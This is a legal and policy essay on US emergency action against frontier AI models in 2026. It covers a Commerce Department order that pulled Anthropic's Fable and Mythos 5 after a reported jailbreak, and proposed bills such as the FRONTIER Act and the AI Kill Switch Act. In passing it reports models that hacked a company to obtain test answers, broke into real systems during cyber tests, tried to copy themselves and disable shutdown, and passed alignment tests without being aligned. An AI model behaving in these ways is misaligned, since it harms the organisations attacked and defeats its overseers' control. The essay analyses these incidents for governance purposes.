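Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Whether the rule covers Fable depends on what "releases" means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that a chatbot's user receives the technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009,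 2011 and 2014, did not treat remote use of software as an export. The House's remote-access bill, passed in January, also suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control remote access.

The department could reply that using a model can give away the technology. A rival developer can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly.

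Rozenshtein is more willing to find some authority for the order. He suggests that a particular answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to build something already controlled, such as a hacking tool. The possible theories of that authority would apply to very different groups of people.

| What the department might be controlling | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
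|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain such answers | The letter did not identify the answers or the controlled items they would help to build |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The department had long said that remote use of software was not an export |

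The letter relied on the broadest theory. It also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to everyone, including Canadians. A narrower order about the weights, or about users linked to those countries' intelligence services, would have been easier to defend. As written, the order probably exceeded the department's powers.

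No court settled the order's legality while it was in force. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The government therefore got what it wanted using an untested legal theory, and it can still use that theory again.

### Approval without a licensing law

On June 26, the day Lutnick released Mythos 5 to selected partners, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model widely, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI does not appear to have received a formal order.

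In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 required, but they did not publish it. CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public still did not know by October 13 which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

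In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the government now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. He considers the programme "voluntary" in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. He also worries that a government that picks trusted partners in secret could give one political party's campaign an advanced model before an election, but not the other's.

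The argument that licensing now exists in practice seems mostly right. Any sensible company would have noticed the June 12 letter, and Lutnick used the word "approve". But Conner cannot prove that OpenAI cooperated out of fear. The company might have wanted good relations with the government anyway, and it described the limited launch as a short-term step. A 12-day delay for one model is also weak evidence of a permanent system.

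If so, it is a bad form of licensing. Unlike an applicant for a nuclear licence, a developer that receives an informal request has no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal. It also may not want to annoy officials who can send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. By disclaiming a formal system, the administration avoided the duties that come with one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argued in June that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the department may have no tool except private orders to single companies.

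### Was the June order justified?

Supporters of quick action reasonably argue that a jailbreak can spread online within hours, while writing a rule with public comment usually takes months. If anybody could have used the Amazon technique to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, a few days' delay might have let criminals or foreign spies into power grids and banks. Nobody can undo the theft of data, but Anthropic could restore access to Fable within a day. Some critics accept part of this argument. Mayer Brown, which considers the order unprecedented, says the public record gives some basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use the models. Conner concedes that the action "may have been legitimate".

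The danger, if real, was also far more immediate than most of the dangers in the debate over AI. The public already had the model, and somebody had shown a way past its safeguards. An official who believed Sacks's description of the jailbreak could think the threat imminent without relying on a forecast about superintelligence.

The public evidence for that description is weak, though. Officials needed to know how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. If Anthropic's tests are right, it added almost nothing, and the order denied foreigners help that they could get from a Chinese model. Officials could have tried the same prompts on a few other models before sending the letter, probably in an afternoon. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing group, later examined Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed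 that both were extraordinarily strong. The government may have had secret evidence of something worse, but its decision to let Fable return after 18 days with an improved classifier suggests that any such problem was fairly easy to fix.

Whether the order was necessary depends largely on whether Sacks was right that Anthropic had refused to act. If he was, officials had already tried the mildest measure and had better grounds for an order. Even then, they could have stopped short of a worldwide ban by giving the company a written deadline of a day or two, or by ordering it to turn off Fable's help with cybersecurity until it had a fix. The inclusion of Mythos 5 is especially hard to explain. The jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, which Mythos 5 never fully had, and the company had offered Mythos 5 only to selected defenders. The Amazon report therefore gave officials no new reason to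 take Mythos 5 away from those defenders.

The order harmed some of the people it was supposed to protect. Axios notes that allied countries lost a tool they had been using for cyber work, and defenders in the United States lost it too. Fable was also a commercial product available to hundreds of millions of people. But the interruption was short, and Anthropic's older models kept working. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, losing two new models for 18 days would have been a small loss by comparison. The restriction on foreigners was also poorly matched to the danger, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. The letter's terms would have allowed the American to keep his access, and he lost it only because Anthropic could not tell him apart from a foreigner.

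The order ended in less than three weeks, while American emergencies often last for years. But the letter had no sunset clause and did not say what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. The order ended quickly because both sides wanted it to. Anthropic was losing business, and Rozenshtein suggests that the government feared a long ban would shake confidence in American AI. Another company might have less to bargain with. Anthropic's promises to the government also outlast the order, and it made at least some of them while its main product was off the market.

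The order was weakest on review, because no judge or independent body had to approve it before or after it took effect. Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot simply argue that the department misjudged the evidence.

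Lin's test for skipping notice, from the Pentagon case, is a fair guide to what officials owed Anthropic. They had a much stronger claim to urgency in June than Hegseth had in February, so they may have been right not to wait for a full hearing. But Anthropic could not have used advance notice of the jailbreak to do harm, as a terrorist group can by moving its money when it hears about a freeze. The company could only have started fixing the problem. Officials could have sent it the Amazon report and given it a few hours to reply, which might have exposed a factual mistake, as it would have with Michael's memo.

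An outside review would also have helped address the suspicion that the order was revenge. Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and officials reportedly had no plans at first to control similar models from other companies. The request to OpenAI two weeks later, however, is some evidence that officials were worried about hacking in general. A judge who could see the classified evidence might have been able to tell whether that worry or the February quarrel prompted the letter. By the autumn, members of Congress had introduced bills that would give the government a clearer power to stop a dangerous model and give developers a way to contest the use of that power.

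## Proposed limits on emergency action over AI, 2024 to 2026

Most proposals that followed the June order would let officials stop a model once they find it dangerous enough. How much such a rule restrains them depends on what counts as evidence and how much of it they have.

### The evidence for an imminent danger

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model trusted with important work pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not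 yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

That is reassuring about the probability of catastrophe for now, but less so with each more capable model. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

Several break-ins in 2026 showed that AI models can misbehave outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration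 had given them access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their targets were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found only those four cases, and no others as bad. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the models no opportunity to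 attack anybody, so they are a poor guide to what the models do when they have one. The British tests tell us little about ordinary use because they asked the model to hack. The companies reported nothing close to a catastrophe in any of these cases.

The evidence on timing comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

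If a dangerous capability was four years away at the old pace, it is two years away at twice that pace, more than three and a half years away at 1.1 times, and less than a year and a half away at 2.9 times. One can therefore use METR's finding to shorten an existing forecast, but not to make one in the first place.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

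The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are not yet any settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on a company's alignment tests may just have learned to do well on tests.

An official in December 2026 had good evidence that models sometimes attack real systems and fair evidence that progress had sped up. But there was no public evidence that a particular model was about to cause a particular catastrophe. The available evidence justified more inspection but would not have met any of the self-defence standards for striking first.

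### Declaring an emergency or passing a law

In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that he accepted the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". The speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

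The Act gives this role to the president because a declaration activates powers that other statutes grant to the executive, such as blocking foreign transactions. A senator has no such powers, and Congress doesn't need a declaration because it can pass a law whenever it has the votes.

Sanders wants Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill had not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

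Although Sanders talked about an emergency, he proposed ordinary regulation, which legislators would debate and which would apply to everyone. The June 12 order was an emergency power, though nobody called it that. Legislators also don't have to show that harm is imminent to pass a statute, because they often forbid things whose dangers are distant. But the statute has to be clear. If engineers cannot tell whether a system has a "precursor" trait, officials will have to decide case by case, and the ban could give them much of the discretion that an emergency power would.

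Sanders compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which any state would shut down. The comparison fits his remedy better than his evidence. A health inspector acts under a published code, and Sanders is asking Congress for something similar. But the inspector can also point to customers who are already sick, while nobody has yet seen an AI system threaten human survival.

Frazier fears that officials, state as well as federal, will get used to invoking emergency powers before any emergency occurs. The record of American emergencies gives him good reason to worry. But a rule against acting before an emergency would keep officials from acting in time if the first unmistakable sign of danger were the catastrophe itself. His warning is a better argument for passing a law in advance than for waiting to see what happens.

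The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict an AI model temporarily, but wants Congress to pass a law requiring disclosure and court review, and possibly allowing a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority officials used, including an export-control letter or a new emergency power.

The override would be weaker than it sounds. Since 1983, Congress has been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress could avoid this veto by making an order expire after a month unless both houses approve it, as the ARTICLE ONE Act would have done for national emergencies.

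### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills that would create an emergency power over AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Either bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Most of the bill is ordinary regulation. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about those models and report serious incidents. The largest companies would also need a licensed outside body, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether they manage catastrophic risk well enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one backed by strong powers.

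The stick is Section 8, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is how it would work:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
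2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the company the evidence and prove that it is adequate.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.

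A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it, which the June letter did not do.

"Imminent" has a weaker meaning in this bill than in the law of self-defence. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the risk has to be present or impending, so the harm itself can be years away. A Secretary could argue that a model which might help someone make a virus in 2030 already presents such a risk. If Congress means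 that the harm must be close, it should write that into the definition.

The bill also leaves unclear whether a model is dangerous if other models can do the same things, a question that mattered in June. It covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which suggests that a company could defend itself by showing that competitors' models give the same help. But the exemption for public information applies only to information available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot might not count.

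The bill's most serious weakness is that no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The only exception is for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A company that believed an order was revenge for criticising the government would probably have to wait. The June order lasted 18 days, so it would have ended before any court could review it. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer.

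To keep officials from avoiding these rules, another provision makes Section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other order issued on that ground. This is a valuable limit, but an official could evade it by giving a different reason or by giving none, as Lutnick did in June.

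The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. In October the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a leaked Anthropic draft that was a variation on the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than nothing given the state laws it would displace.

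### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day. It would require large AI companies to keep a working way to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down entirely. Without one, a company could not obey an order to switch off a model. Semafor notes that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. A legal duty to maintain a switch would not guarantee that it worked, but regular tests could reveal some failures before an emergency.

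The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. This requirement would satisfy Frazier's demand for an actual emergency better than the FRONTIER Act does. Some covered incidents are severe, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage, but others require no minimum harm. A model that hides an action from a monitoring system or pursues a goal its developer did not intend can qualify.

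The bill also has an odd gap, because the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI happened during tests. Lawyers could argue that a test connected to the real internet by mistake was no longer a test, but the bill should settle the point, since a model that attacks a stranger's computer does the same damage whether or not it is being tested.

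The bill is also weaker on models that a company uses only internally. It covers companies that sell access to an AI system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It might not cover a laboratory that used an unreleased model only to build its successor, although this is the case that most worries people who fear runaway AI research. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which is a better safeguard than anything in Section 8. The other safeguards are weak. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, without waiting for a second order as it would have to under the FRONTIER Act. But neither request suspends the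 order automatically, and the order has no end date. Disobeying it could cost $20 million a day.

### Planning before the emergency

Both bills concentrate on the order itself. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked at what the US government would need before it could issue a sensible one. They considered three emergencies: an AI that escapes control after speeding up its own development, a foreign actor that steals model weights, and terrorists who use a public model to make a biological weapon. They recommended regular interviews with laboratory staff, a hotline with trained experts, government auditors inside companies, emergency drills, and "red lines" that would activate a response plan.

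In the first scenario, one generation of AI makes research two or three times faster, and the next makes it ten times faster. The developer then loses control within days or months. Under the proposal, the government would halt development and secure the model weights within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, ideally before the rapid acceleration.

METR's estimate for Anthropic overlaps with the earlier of those two generations. The scenario was invented to test the government's readiness, so the overlap doesn't mean that the emergency is one generation away. METR also measured improvement on tasks with clear answers, which may not carry over to research in general. But the overlap shows why a red line needs a clearly defined measurement. If the government had set one at "twice the normal speed", officials could have argued for months about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

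China has added AI to its existing system for handling disasters. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a risk for authorities to monitor, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A government standards committee has also issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies that define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. China therefore already has a standing framework for graduated responses, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would only make the Secretary consider requiring companies to build one. But Zhang and colleagues find that existing Chinese rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

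A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. Two lines are better than one because officials can respond to the first with a mild measure while they still have time to learn more.

The European Union has the strongest standing power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary EU code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, gives them two days to report an incident that seriously and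 irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, while Lieu and Moran's bill would allow 15 days. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts internal tests beyond the Commission's reach, which would leave much the same gap as in the Kill Switch Act.

Britain has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but no power designed for AI. Ministers can make emergency regulations if serious harm to human welfare has occurred or is about to occur, the need is urgent, and existing laws might be too slow or too weak. The regulations must be proportionate, and they lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. These safeguards are among the best in any of the arrangements, but ministers would have to write the rules for AI during a crisis. The rules also could not cover a model running on an American company's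 computers in Virginia.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect international rules on AI to come only after a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, they cite the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crash as failures that made governments cooperate. They therefore want diplomats to draft treaties now, with agreed red lines, so that governments can adopt them quickly. They also want each government to define in advance what would trigger its crisis powers, under democratic accountability.

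The plan would prevent some of the harm frightened legislators do when they write laws in a hurry, but it depends on the first crisis being survivable. Governments could still negotiate after Chernobyl, whereas none would exist after extinction. The plan is useful preparation if AI disasters start small, but people who don't expect that need some other reason to agree in advance.

| | What triggers action | How long it lasts | Who checks it |
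|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90-day orders with no limit on renewals | The Commerce Department; courts only after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | No end date | Homeland Security; an appeals court |
| Center for American Progress | Left to Congress | Temporary | Courts, perhaps Congress |
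| Sanders's bill | Nothing, since the ban applies to everyone | As long as the law stands | Ordinary courts |
| EU AI Act | The Commission thinks a measure necessary | No fixed end date | EU courts |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Serious harm that has occurred or is about to | 30 days, unless ministers make new regulations | Parliament within seven days; courts |
| Wasil and colleagues | Red lines set in advance | A halt within 48 hours, after which senior officials decide | Auditors inside companies |
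| Chinese guidelines | An incident at one of four levels of severity | Until recovery is complete | Companies assess their own response |
| Chatham House | Red lines set in advance | Left to each government | Democratic accountability |

### Would the limits work in a fast or invisible emergency?

People who want wider powers can object to every limit in the table by arguing that the decisive moment might pass within hours, or that nobody outside the company might notice it. These are separate problems, and a limit can address one without addressing the other.

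A requirement for evidence seems the most vulnerable limit, because collecting evidence takes time. But officials don't need the same amount for every order. Suppose stopping a model costs $50 million a day, and the model might enable a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage. A two-day stop costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the attack is more than 1 percent. For a 45-day stop, which costs $2.25 billion, the chance must be more than 22.5 percent, and for a 90-day stop, more than 45 percent. A law could therefore require very little evidence at first and much more after a few days. On these numbers, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days is a long time to stop a model on a preliminary determination.

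Officials should not make this calculation themselves during a crisis, because an official who replaced $10 billion with the value of all human life could justify almost any order. Congress would have to set the standard of proof beforehand.

Hidden dangers are a harder problem, but a lower standard of proof would not solve it. An official who sees no sign of danger has no reason to stop one company's model instead of another's. Auditors, whistleblowers and incident reports can reveal some of these dangers. If a model successfully hides its abilities, the only protection is a rule that applies whether or not anyone notices the danger, such as a limit on training or a required level of security. Those rules belong in ordinary legislation, so the possibility of a hidden emergency is a poor argument for broader emergency powers.

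Officials may also not know the least restrictive measure in the first few hours. They could stop a model completely and narrow the order once they understood the problem. The FRONTIER Act partly requires this, because the Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed. The approach is safe only if the first measure is reversible. Lieu and Moran's bill sensibly requires companies to preserve the weights of any model they switch off, and requires officials to consider moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. Without such a backup, shutting down a model that a hospital relies on could itself endanger patients.

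A sunset clause does not slow officials down, since it takes effect only at the end of an order. An order might expire while the model is still dangerous, perhaps because the company or the model has behaved well for 45 days. Renewal solves this problem if officials have used the time to investigate. But if the same Secretary decides on every renewal, the time limit could become a formality, as it has for invention secrecy orders. Renewal should therefore also require the agreement of a court or, as Ackerman proposed, a legislative majority that grows with each renewal.

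Independent review can also come after the order. American law already lets the Attorney General start an urgent national security wiretap without a court order, if the government applies to a special court within seven days. A law on AI could set a similar deadline, keep the order in force until the judge decided, and let the judge see classified evidence. There is a real risk that a judge might misunderstand the evidence and release a dangerous model, but the court could call on independent experts, and a Commerce Secretary can misunderstand the evidence too. The possibility of a fast emergency justifies delaying review by days, but it does not explain why the FRONTIER Act would keep courts out for up to 45 days.

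Disclosure creates a conflict, because evidence that a model is dangerous may help others build one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, but redaction can also hide important information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of two. The private version added that it was "plausible" the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a red line were set at two, readers of the public version would not know that Anthropic might have crossed it.

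Legislators and judges need the unredacted evidence for an emergency order, and companies should not choose what officials see. The public doesn't need the training methods, but it should at least learn that an order exists, whom it affects and roughly why. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a company could lose a model for weeks without an official public explanation. Even MIRI's draft treaty would require a government that bombed a data centre to publish its reasons, though it could wait until security permitted.

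Neither bill requires officials to treat companies equally. Equal treatment may be impossible at first, because when a laboratory builds the first dangerous model, no competitor has a comparable one yet. The government should not have to investigate every competitor before it stops a model that is already helping criminals. But it could test the other leading models within a few days, then restrict any with the same ability or explain why it did not. If a foreign model that anyone can download has that ability, restricting only the American one may achieve little, and officials would have to show that the order still reduced the danger.
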